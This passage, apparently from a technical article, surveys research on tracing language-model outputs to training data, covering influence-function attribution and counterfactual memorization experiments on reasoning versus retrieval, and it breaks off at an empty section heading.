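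In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether EK-FAC scores predict what happens when developers change the data. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, then retrained four models with one to seven billion parameters. Deleting the selected 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. But rewriting the responses in those examples changed the models' behaviour more, and more consistently, than rewriting responses in randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for finding examples that mattered, but they didn't reliably predict the effect of removing them.

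Which documents appear to matter also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well about which documents mattered, but those that used different kinds agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task.

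### Removing a pattern from the pretraining data

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most informative test for pretraining. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained each one again after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern. They gave both versions pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full data preferred the correct sentence, the removed sentences had presumably taught it that preference, and influence scores should identify them.

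They did the same for facts, such as which country a city is in. For each fact, they removed the sentences that mention both the city and the country. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two, unless its name was very common.

They ranked the training sentences by each one's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. For the largest models, the table shows precision, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the target material.

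| Target material | Example (correct / incorrect) | Test items | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 86% (K-FAC) | Lower |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 51% (K-FAC) | Lower |
| Word order after "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 50% (K-FAC) | About equal |
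| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 354 | 30% (K-FAC) | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 52 | 35% (TrackStar) | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 261 | 26% (TrackStar) | Lower |

All the influence-score figures are far better than chance. For example, the sentences filtered out for all the facts together made up only 0.61% of the mixed corpus. But even the best influence method's results ranged from nearly nine hits in ten to fewer than three in ten.

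The comparison with BM25, a keyword search, is less clear than it looks. The filter for reflexives searched for words such as "himself", which a keyword search finds by design, so BM25's perfect score there is little evidence that it can trace influence. On facts, the scoring method puts BM25 at a disadvantage. The two versions of a fact differ only in the name of the country, so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for "France" that leaves out "Paris". BM25 did substantially better on facts when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone. Still, a keyword search takes very little compute, and an influence study that doesn't include one cannot show that its gradients added anything.

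Most of the highly ranked sentences without the full pattern contained partial cues. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy" in "The boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues that tested such indirect evidence. In that study, removing the most influential sentences that grammatical filters had missed lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. This suggests that researchers can use influence scores to find useful training text they would not have thought to look for.

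For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19% named both. Only sentences naming both counted as hits, although the filter had also removed many that named one, so the low precision partly reflects a strict definition. Other misses were artefacts of scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

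The retraining check was also weaker for facts. Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on reflexives from 75% to 50%, but accuracy on facts in the mixed corpus fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. The full model got 52 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 30 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these reversals to interference among the answer options. The two models were also trained on their data in different orders, so some of the 52 differences may be due to chance, and no method could have traced those facts to the removed sentences.

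In other respects the test was easier than real use. It subtracted the influence on a matching incorrect sentence, which someone tracing a chatbot's answer rarely has. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts, "there" and word order, but not for reflexives or words like "anymore".

The team trained each model once, and the largest had about 356 million parameters. They scored a sample of about five million sentences, not the whole corpus. They also chose patterns that plausibly depend on particular sentences. By contrast, a method for computing slopes could come from a combination of algebra lessons, computer code and physics exercises, and no filter could remove all its sources. There is some reason to expect more abstract matches in larger models, but nobody has run this kind of removal test on a model that can solve hard mathematics problems.

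### One answer or many

Average scores were more reliable than individual rankings. In most combinations of grammatical pattern, method and corpus size, the removed sentences had a higher average score than the rest of the corpus, even where many of the ten top-ranked sentences were not among them. The exceptions were gradient similarity on words like "anymore" and on reflexives, and K-FAC on reflexives.

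Suppose a researcher computes scores for several hundred slope questions and finds that worked solutions rank above other pages on the same topic. Chance errors in individual scores will partly cancel out, so the finding could be sound even if many of the rankings are wrong. But if the method ranks short texts too highly, or gives too little weight to text that the model has learned well, it will do so for every question, and these systematic errors will not cancel. The researcher can guard against them by comparing the results with those for similar questions that need no calculation, and by repeating the analysis with a different method and a keyword search.

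The claim that one particular page made the model answer 2 is much harder to support. Another training run or another method might rank a different page first. Even a stable score would describe a small adjustment to the finished model, not the result of training without the page. A high score makes the page a good candidate for a removal experiment.

A pattern across many documents shows which kinds of text tend to support an answer, but adding up their influence scores does not reliably predict what would happen if all those texts were missing. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line estimate rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. In the toy example, the estimate likewise missed a third of the true shift when one number in three was removed.

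## What attribution studies found about reasoning

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Nobody had previously done this for a network with more than about 300 million. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, they compared the training texts that most influenced small and large models' answers to the same questions.

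One question described a girl who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asked for the total. For a model with 810 million parameters, one text ranked highly for influence was a legal document about the clips that should have stopped a lift from falling. It shares the word "clips" with the question but contains no arithmetic. For the largest model, the top-ranked text solved a trigonometry problem, and the next worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls. The language a text was written in also mattered less in larger models. English texts that influenced an answer in English had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish versions in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

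We would expect these more abstract matches if larger models learn more general methods. But Grosse and colleagues also found that a text had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the text's influence fell almost to zero. This is surprising because a person who learns that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation can use that fact in either direction.

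### Comparing calculation with recall

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare reasoning directly with recall. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that had the same training data. According to their blog post about the project, Ruis expected to find that the models were retrieving the answers to individual steps.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions that required working step by step. The reasoning questions asked both models to calculate slopes. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model also solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The team chose types of problem that the models could solve at least 80% of the time. Each model also answered 20 control questions, which resembled the others but needed no recall or calculation.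 For example, one stated that a line had a slope of −22 and then asked for its slope.

The team then estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) had influenced each answer, including its intermediate steps. Ranking the whole corpus for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they drew six documents from every training batch. To make long and short answers comparable, they divided each influence score by −log p(answer | question), the answer's total loss.

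The researchers correlated the 5 million document influence scores for every pair of questions. A correlation near 1 means that the same documents supported or opposed both answers to a similar degree. A correlation near 0 means that a document's influence on one answer doesn't help predict its influence on the other.

Factual questions hardly correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.06 for the 7B model and 0.03 for the 35B model. Slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32 with one another for the 7B model, even though each used different numbers. The control question about the slope of −22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with them.

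Some pairs of control questions did correlate, at up to 0.38, so the team also applied a stricter test. For each type of problem, they found the highest correlation between a problem of that type and a question that needed no reasoning, then counted how many of the 190 pairs of problems within the type exceeded it.

| Type of problem | Model | Pairs above the highest non-reasoning correlation |
|---|---|---|
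| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |

The result is convincing for slopes and weaker for arithmetic. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities mainly explain the correlations for linear equations. They also found no sign that documents which helped with one type of problem tended to help with another.

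### Looking for the answers

To test for retrieval, the team searched each question's top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords and a larger language model, and checked the matches by hand. They used a lenient standard that favored the retrieval hypothesis, counting an answer as found even when the steps were split across documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

For the 7B model, the researchers found the answers to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35B model, the figures were 30% and zero. The 35B model's factual questions were more obscure (one asked when Yale's Beinecke Library opened), which probably explains why they found fewer of those answers.

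Documents that show how to calculate a slope, either with a formula or in code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. The top 100 is 0.002% of the documents searched. In total, the team identified 7 documents with code for the calculation and 13 with equations.

Code in general was also heavily overrepresented among the most influential documents for reasoning. This is weaker evidence, because code was overrepresented both among the documents that most lowered the probability of the answers and in the rankings for the control questions. The slope documents are more informative because they contain the method the question requires.

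### What the search could have missed

The most serious objection is that the team searched only a sample of the corpus. Suppose the full corpus is a thousand times larger. A fact stated on 5,000 pages will then appear in the sample about five times, but a worked solution on one page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there. The models could have relied on rare documents outside the sample, and the gap between 55% and 7.4% may partly reflect how often facts recur on the web.

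Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and give three reasons to doubt it: the highly ranked documents were plainly relevant, the correlations were strong and mostly absent from the controls, and many answers were in the sample but did not rank highly. The third reason is strongest for arithmetic. In a random part of the sample, the team found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and none of those answers ranked in the top 500. For the slope and equation questions combined, they found answers to only three steps, so few answers could have ranked highly.

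The models are unlikely to have retrieved whole answers to the slope questions, because most of those questions have probably never appeared on a web page. The coordinates ran up to 100, which allows more than a million different questions even if the slope must be a whole number.

The study is evidence against the models retrieving whole solutions, but it does not show whether they calculated or recalled the small results within them. Retrieval of individual steps is much harder to rule out, because standard influence scores can understate the importance of memorized text. A model could have memorized its multiplication tables even if no page of them ranked highly for influence.

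Another objection is that the calculation treated the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, as fixed. It also ignored the fine-tuning data, on the grounds that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that difficult mathematics examples and easy code examples improved reasoning in both subjects. This transfer was broader than what Ruis and colleagues saw in pretraining, though this analysis also treated the attention layers as fixed.

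For the 35B model, the top documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence on reasoning than on factual recall, contrary to the expectation that reasoning draws a little on many documents. The models still relied less on each document, relative to the length of the answer, when reasoning than when recalling facts. Both findings can be true because 4 units out of 10 is a smaller amount than 30 out of 100 but a larger share. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in the training data before a model memorizes it, which would spread the influence over many pages. They also warn that the result could be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

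The two models' scores were also nearly uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02 across the 36 questions that both models answered and 0.03 across the slope questions alone. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model learned from very different data. But some of the low correlation may come from the method or from chance differences between training runs, and one model of each size isn't enough to tell.

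Ruis and colleagues tested whether the method finds documents that affect a model's performance, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction, then removed 2,000 of the examples and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 57% when they removed examples at random and 38% when they removed those the method ranked most influential. This supports the method, but the same kind of test on pretraining data would require far more computation. They write of such research that "all we can do is provide evidence, and not proof".

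### A general method or a template?

Suppose that the correlations are real and that the models didn't retrieve their solutions. They could still have learned either a transferable procedure or a template that works only for questions in a familiar form. To see why correlations cannot separate the two, split the influence of document k on question q into a part that is the same for all slope questions and a part that is specific to this one:

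influence(k, q) = cₖ + sₖq.

If the specific parts are unrelated and vary equally from question to question, the correlation between two slope questions is

Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(s)).

A correlation of 0.89 then means the common part accounts for 89% of the variation. It doesn't show what the questions have in common, which could be the calculation, the wording or the layout of the answer.

The layout of the answers clearly affected how closely their scores correlated. The 35B model's answers to one pair of slope questions were identical except for the numbers, and their scores correlated at 0.89. Another pair of questions had the same answer, −22, but the responses were formatted differently, and their scores correlated at 0.55. Layout did not explain all of the correlation, since the scores for one pair of answers that looked very different still correlated at 0.35.

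A model might have learned to answer questions about the slope of a line through two points by filling in a template, in which it copies the coordinates, subtracts twice, and divides. That would be shallow generalization, but the documents it learned the template from would influence its answers to all such questions, just as they would if it had learned a transferable procedure from them. Because the slope questions shared the same wording, the correlations would be high in both cases.

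The control questions don't show whether the model uses a transferable procedure or a template tied to wording, because they removed both the calculation and the pair of points that would trigger a template. A better test would change one at a time. A question about how fast a tank fills keeps the calculation but changes the wording, while a question about the midpoint between two points keeps most of the wording but changes the calculation. The documents that influence slope answers should also influence the tank answer if the model uses a transferable procedure, but should overlap more with those that influence the midpoint answer if it uses a template.

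The models' own answers contain some evidence of narrow learning. According to Ruis and colleagues, the 35B model reached 80% accuracy on equations only when the solution was positive and the unknown was called x. It did worse with y or z, although the letter makes no difference to the algebra. When the 7B model calculated the slope between (93, 28) and (74, 47), it correctly reached 19/−19. It then multiplied by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line", which is not part of the method. This should have given 1, but the model still gave the correct answer, −1. Influence scores measure what made this text probable, including the mistaken step, so they can't show that the model had learned a sound procedure.

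### Mapping regions of the corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, so Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, averaged them over large groups of documents. They studied OLMo3-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma 3, is public. They sorted web pages by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 regions such as "literature, customer support". They scored about 5.7 million documents.

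The researchers compared four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are parts of MMLU that test knowledge, one of social sciences and one of science and mathematics (STEM). If reasoning in general drew on a particular kind of text, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge should have had similar profiles across the 576 regions.

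The project website *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) reports that the training-data profile of ARC-Challenge, a reasoning test, was much closer to those of two knowledge tests than to that of SocialIQA, the other reasoning test. SocialIQA's profile correlated with the other three at only 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. SocialIQA drew more on literature, social life and question-and-answer pages, and the other tests drew more on documentation and technical writing. ARC-Challenge's questions may depend mostly on knowledge, or the profiles may partly reflect the style of exam questions.

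A single region exaggerates the contrast. Customer-support pages about literature scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and below average for the other tests. That one region, out of 576, accounts for about 44% (16²/576) of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to roughly 0.35 to 0.37, assuming these are ordinary (Pearson) correlations. That is still well below 0.76, so the separation remains, but it is less extreme than in the published figures.

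Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to test whether the map identified text that mattered. They trained the model further to make 200 chosen documents less probable while trying to preserve its performance on other text. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the most influential documents for a benchmark with unlearning random documents. They ran each comparison three times. The table shows the median extra accuracy lost by unlearning influential documents rather than random ones.

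| Benchmark | Extra damage, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test confirmed the map for SocialIQA but not convincingly for the others. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The difference was about three of the benchmark's 1,172 questions, which Matlin and colleagues treat as noise.

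The paper and the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), also differ on the size of the random sets. The paper gives them the same size as the targeted sets, while the page describes sets of 1,000 documents. If the random sets were larger, the SocialIQA result would be more impressive, and the reversal for ARC-Challenge might only mean that the model had more to unlearn.

The map also left out arXiv, Wikipedia, and specialized collections of code and mathematics, because its labels were designed for ordinary web pages. Ruis and colleagues found code and mathematics especially influential for reasoning, so the map may have missed the documents that matter most for science questions. Even a perfect map would show only what kind of text supports an ability, not whether the model learned stored answers, templates or general procedures from that text.

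### Training on procedures without subject matter

A more direct way to test whether procedures carry over is to teach a model one and see what else it then learns more easily. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) generated training sequences from simple rules. Some sequences were correctly nested brackets, and others required the model to sort a list, delete its duplicates or merge two lists. The symbols had no meaning, and the team reset the model's representation of every symbol before the next stage. The model therefore had no facts or solved exercises to retrieve later.

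The researchers trained small networks first on one kind of sequence and then on a different task. In one task, the network was given 30 pairs of symbols and had to recall the partner of one of them. Networks without the first stage reached about 10% accuracy, while networks that had first learned to nest brackets reached 98%. Shuffling the first-stage sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed the rule, eliminated the advantage, so the benefit must have come from the structure of the sequences and not merely from extra training.

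Procedural data also helped models learn from ordinary data. A model trained on about 2 million procedural tokens before hundreds of millions of tokens of web text needed only 55% of the text to reach the same loss as a model trained without them. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics, and the best result for mathematics used about 10 million procedural tokens. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also improved.

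But training on a procedure helped with only some tasks. Learning to remove duplicates improved accuracy on sorting from 82.7% to 93.5%, but reduced accuracy on addition with the digits reversed from 76.4% to 44.6%. The earlier study *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also found that different procedures improved different skills and that some brought no benefit. Neither result fits the idea that training on rules gives a model a general ability to reason.

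Much of the benefit for recall came from the attention layers. A network that had learned to remove duplicates reached 18.9% on the recall task when Jiang and colleagues transferred all of it, and 88.9% when they kept only its attention layers and reset the rest. Grosse's team and Ruis's team left attention layers out of their influence calculations, so they could have missed documents that taught the models general ways of handling information.

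These experiments show that structure learned from one kind of problem can help a model learn another that looks quite different. This is evidence of transfer, and neither retrieval nor a template tied to particular wording can explain it. However, the networks still had to train on each new task, and the researchers tested them on new examples of the same kind. A fully transferable procedure would also have to work on an unfamiliar kind of problem without that extra training.

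## Counterfactual memorization: what changes when an example is left out

The experiments on procedural data compared networks that had practised a rule with networks that had not. Researchers can make the same comparison for a single training example. They train some models with it and others without it, and then test all of them on it. Influence functions are a cheap estimate of what leaving an example out would do, whereas this method measures it directly. The average difference in performance is the example's counterfactual memorization:

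mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x).

The definition comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which applied it to classifiers, models that assign labels to items such as photographs. The paper measures performance as the probability that the model gives an example the label it has in the training data. It treats a label as memorized if leaving the example out of training lowers that probability by more than a fixed value such as 0.5. In that case, the model fits the example when trained on it but would be unlikely to predict its label from the rest of the data.

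Removing examples one at a time would be ruinously expensive, because training runs vary by chance and each removal needs many of them. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, put the cost for a dataset of 50,000 examples at millions of runs. They found a way to share the runs among all the examples:

1. Draw a random subset of the training data and train a model on it. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.
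2. For each example, separate the models whose subset included it from those whose subset did not.
3. Test both groups on the example and subtract one average from the other.

In an invented example, a team trains 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data, so about 100 models see any given example and 300 do not. On a slope exercise, 92 of the 100 models that saw it answer correctly, as do 270 of the 300 that did not. The score is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02, so hardly any models needed to see the exercise to answer it. This score is indistinguishable from zero, because with this many models chance alone produces differences of about 0.03. Another question asks in which year a small village built its bridge. Of the 100 models that saw it, 85 answer correctly, compared with 30 of the 300 that did not. The score is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so most models needed to see this question to answer it.

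### Why a good learner memorizes rare cases

Feldman argues that a learner may need to memorize in order to generalize well. The argument starts from the observation that natural data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of case together make up a large share of the data. A collection of bird photographs, for example, will include many species that appear only once.

One such photograph in a dataset of n might show a species that accounts for about one in n of all bird photographs. The species will then probably turn up again, and remembering the label will help. Or the photograph might be an outlier that will never recur, and remembering its label is useless. The learner can't tell which from a single photograph, so the best policy is to memorize both kinds. In Feldman's numerical example, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 kinds of item, and the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional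 to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the roughly 15% it could have achieved.

The argument applies only when the learner cannot work out the label from other examples, so it covers the names of birds but not slopes. It explains why a capable model would memorize a great deal, but not why it would memorize when a rule is available. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

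Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on photographs. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, they found 1,015 pairs in which memorizing a training image considerably raised accuracy on one particular test image. When they removed the training images in those pairs, accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72% to 45%. The most strongly linked pairs were mostly near-duplicates, but more than 80% of the links were weaker, and most of those joined different photographs that looked alike. For example, memorizing a photograph of an unusual bee helped the network recognize a similar bee in another photograph. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can also combine rare things they have memorized.

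### What language models memorized

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021; final version 2023). They took about two million documents from each of three corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each corpus, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. They measured performance as the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly from the preceding text.

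Unusual text had the highest scores, including tables, lists, passages in all capitals and pages that mix languages. A press announcement in all capitals scored 0.65. Reports of specific events came next, and a story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A page of stock-option prices, one of many produced from the same template, scored only 0.04.

Some of the hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them. A low score can therefore mean either that a text was easy to predict without memorizing it or that it was too hard to memorize, and only the two averages used to compute the score show which.

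The scores depend on how the models were trained. These models went through their data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes, whereas developers of large models usually make far fewer passes. A single exposure has a weaker effect. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) plots the loss of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, on an inserted text it saw once. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then gradually rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. So the same document could receive different scores depending on how often, and how recently, the model saw it.

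### Fifty copies of one answer

Suppose a model can only retrieve, and the answer it retrieves occurs in fifty documents. Removing one copy changes almost nothing, because the model can still learn the answer from the other 49. If each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, the chance that it misses all 49 is 0.75⁴⁹, less than one in a million, so practically every model in the "without" group has still trained on the answer. The score is close to zero, as it would be if the models had worked the answer out.

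Zhang and colleagues found this pattern among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with near-duplicates, where the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. They wanted this property because they aimed to filter out common knowledge and find rare information that a model had picked up from one place. It is a serious drawback for the dispute over reasoning, because popular exercises have many copies.

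The remedy is to remove more than one document at a time, but what the experiment can show then depends on which ones are removed. The table gives invented scores for the slope exercise, assuming that a model trained on all the documents answers correctly 95% of the time.

| What researchers remove | Score if the model retrieves | Score if it has a general method |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the exercise | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 |
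| All copies, including reworded ones | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |
| Everything about slopes | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 |

Only the middle row distinguishes between the two hypotheses. Removing a single copy leaves the answer in the training data, and removing the whole topic also removes the lessons a model could have learned the method from. But even the middle row can't distinguish a template for slope questions from a transferable procedure, because a model that had learned either would score equally low.

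Removing all copies of an example is also harder than it sounds. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected passages that the models could complete word for word, producing 25 tokens after a 25-token prompt. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and retrained the models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. The researchers searched the corpus for a random few of these and found near-duplicates of each one. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share completed fell to about 1%, and the remaining completions were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

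Copies of a text can also contribute to memorization even when many of their tokens have been changed. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted ten versions of a text in a model's training data, with some tokens replaced in each. They then measured how reliably they could detect from the model that the text had been in the data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.87 when each version had four tokens replaced. It was 0.68 when about a third of the tokens were replaced, still higher than the 0.59 from one exact copy. Researchers who remove only exact matches could therefore mistake retrieval for generalization.

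Some experiments test the effect of a whole type of problem. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters after replacing 0.09% of its training data with synthetic school mathematics problems. The retrained model did significantly better than the original on new problems of this kind, and slightly better on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Memorized answers cannot explain a gain on new problems, so the model must have learned something reusable from the synthetic problems, at least for problems of that kind.

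### Text that is easy to guess

Completing a passage word for word looks like retrieval, but a model can sometimes do it without having stored the passage. After "The murder was committed by", many models might produce "John Doe" because it is a common placeholder name. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a correction that needs no retraining. For an opening p and its continuation s, they count the passage as memorized only if

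P(s | p) > m and P(s | p)/P(s) > n,

where m and n are thresholds. P(s) is the average probability that the model gives to the continuation after openings drawn at random from the training data. A large ratio means that the model associates the continuation with this particular opening. For a passage ending in "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" the ratio was 3.0, and for one ending in "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" it was 3,358.

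To check the ratio, the team retrained a small model, leaving out each of 50 Wikipedia passages in turn. The ratio correlated with counterfactual memorization at 0.71, which makes it a useful but rough substitute. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would otherwise have counted as memorized failed the new criterion, so much of the text that such models appear to have stored may just be common text.

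The correction is less useful for reasoning, because it accounts for popular answers but not for answers a model can calculate. Suppose the training data include a slope exercise with the points (2, 3) and (6, 1137). The answer, 283.5, is very improbable after a random opening. A model that works it out correctly will give it a high probability after the question, so the ratio will be very large and the answer will be classed as memorized.

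In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier separate passages that a model can largely infer from their openings, such as a numbered series of drawing commands, from passages that it recalls because they were heavily duplicated. A classifier using only the model's attention patterns could distinguish, with high accuracy, between guessed passages, recalled passages and passages the model could not complete. That accuracy partly follows from how they defined the groups, since guessed passages tend to repeat their openings and repetition leaves a visible pattern in attention. Still, they found that a significant proportion of the completed passages were guesses, and that the apparent memorization of text seen only a few times might be an illusion.

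### Solving a puzzle but failing its variant

None of these studies of text asked models to solve problems. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies memorization in Knights and Knaves puzzles, where every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight, but then his statement would be false, and knights never lie. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the same kind of reasoning gives the opposite answer, and anyone who has only memorized the first solution will get it wrong.

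Xie and colleagues turned this into a score. It is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not in a slightly altered one:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves when altered).

If a model solves 95 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those 95 once they are altered, its score is 0.50. Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Scores on the eight-character training puzzles reached about 0.50.

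This score doesn't measure counterfactual memorization, because nothing is left out of training. It can also be high without any memorization. A model that applies a sound method carelessly, with an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt, would solve both versions of a puzzle 49% of the time and score 0.70 − 0.49 = 0.21. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not trained on, so some of the inconsistency on training puzzles does seem to come from stored answers.

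The models got better at new puzzles as they memorized more of the training puzzles. Meanwhile, they failed altered versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved. The memorization score can rise while this failure rate falls. For example, a model that solves 40 of 100 training puzzles and fails the altered versions of 36 has a memorization score of 0.36. If it later solves all 100 and fails the altered versions of 50, its score rises to 0.50, but its failure rate drops from 90% to 50%.

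Several further tests suggest that the models had learned more than answers. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After fine-tuning on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with only the final answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from nearly zero. Random guessing would solve one in 256. There are around 10²⁴ such puzzles, so the model cannot have stored a useful fraction of them.

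But the models' method was tied to the usual meanings of "knight" and "knave." It carried over to larger and smaller puzzles, but when the researchers redefined the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell to almost zero. A person who understood the puzzle would only have needed to swap the labels.

### Memorizing a wrong answer while computing the right one

A model can also retrieve and calculate at the same time. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the sums. The rules of addition don't produce those answers, so the networks have to memorize them.

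It did so only after learning to add. Early in training, the network gave the correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels, although it had never seen the correct answers to those sums. Later it switched to the wrong answers from its training data. The researchers then read off the first digit that each layer of the trained network would predict if it were the last. One layer before the end, that digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled sums and matched the memorized answer for about 10%. At the final layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one, which shows that the network was still adding and then overriding the result.

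A second task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" A network has to identify the mentor to work out the correct answer, but not to repeat a memorized wrong one. When Du and colleagues erased the mentor from the network's internal state, the network got worse at giving correct answers and, to a lesser extent, at recalling the memorized wrong ones. Its recall therefore relied partly on the same steps it used for reasoning.

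These were tiny networks trained from scratch, and they answered without writing out any steps, so larger models may behave differently. But the result makes a high counterfactual score harder to interpret. A mislabelled sum would score close to 1, because networks trained without it would give the correct answer instead. The score correctly identifies the output as memorized, but it does not show that the network cannot add, or even that it did not add on this occasion.

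A document that taught a method can also score high. If only one page in the corpus explained what to do with vertical lines, models trained without it would fail its example, so the example would score high. Testing the models on other vertical lines would show whether the page had taught the method. Zhang and colleagues defined a version of their measure for this purpose, which compares performance on a different text x′ with and without x in training. In the news articles they studied, the strongest effects were between almost identical reports. An effect on problems with new numbers and different wording would be much better evidence that a model had learned something general from the page.

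### Why nobody has done this with a frontier model

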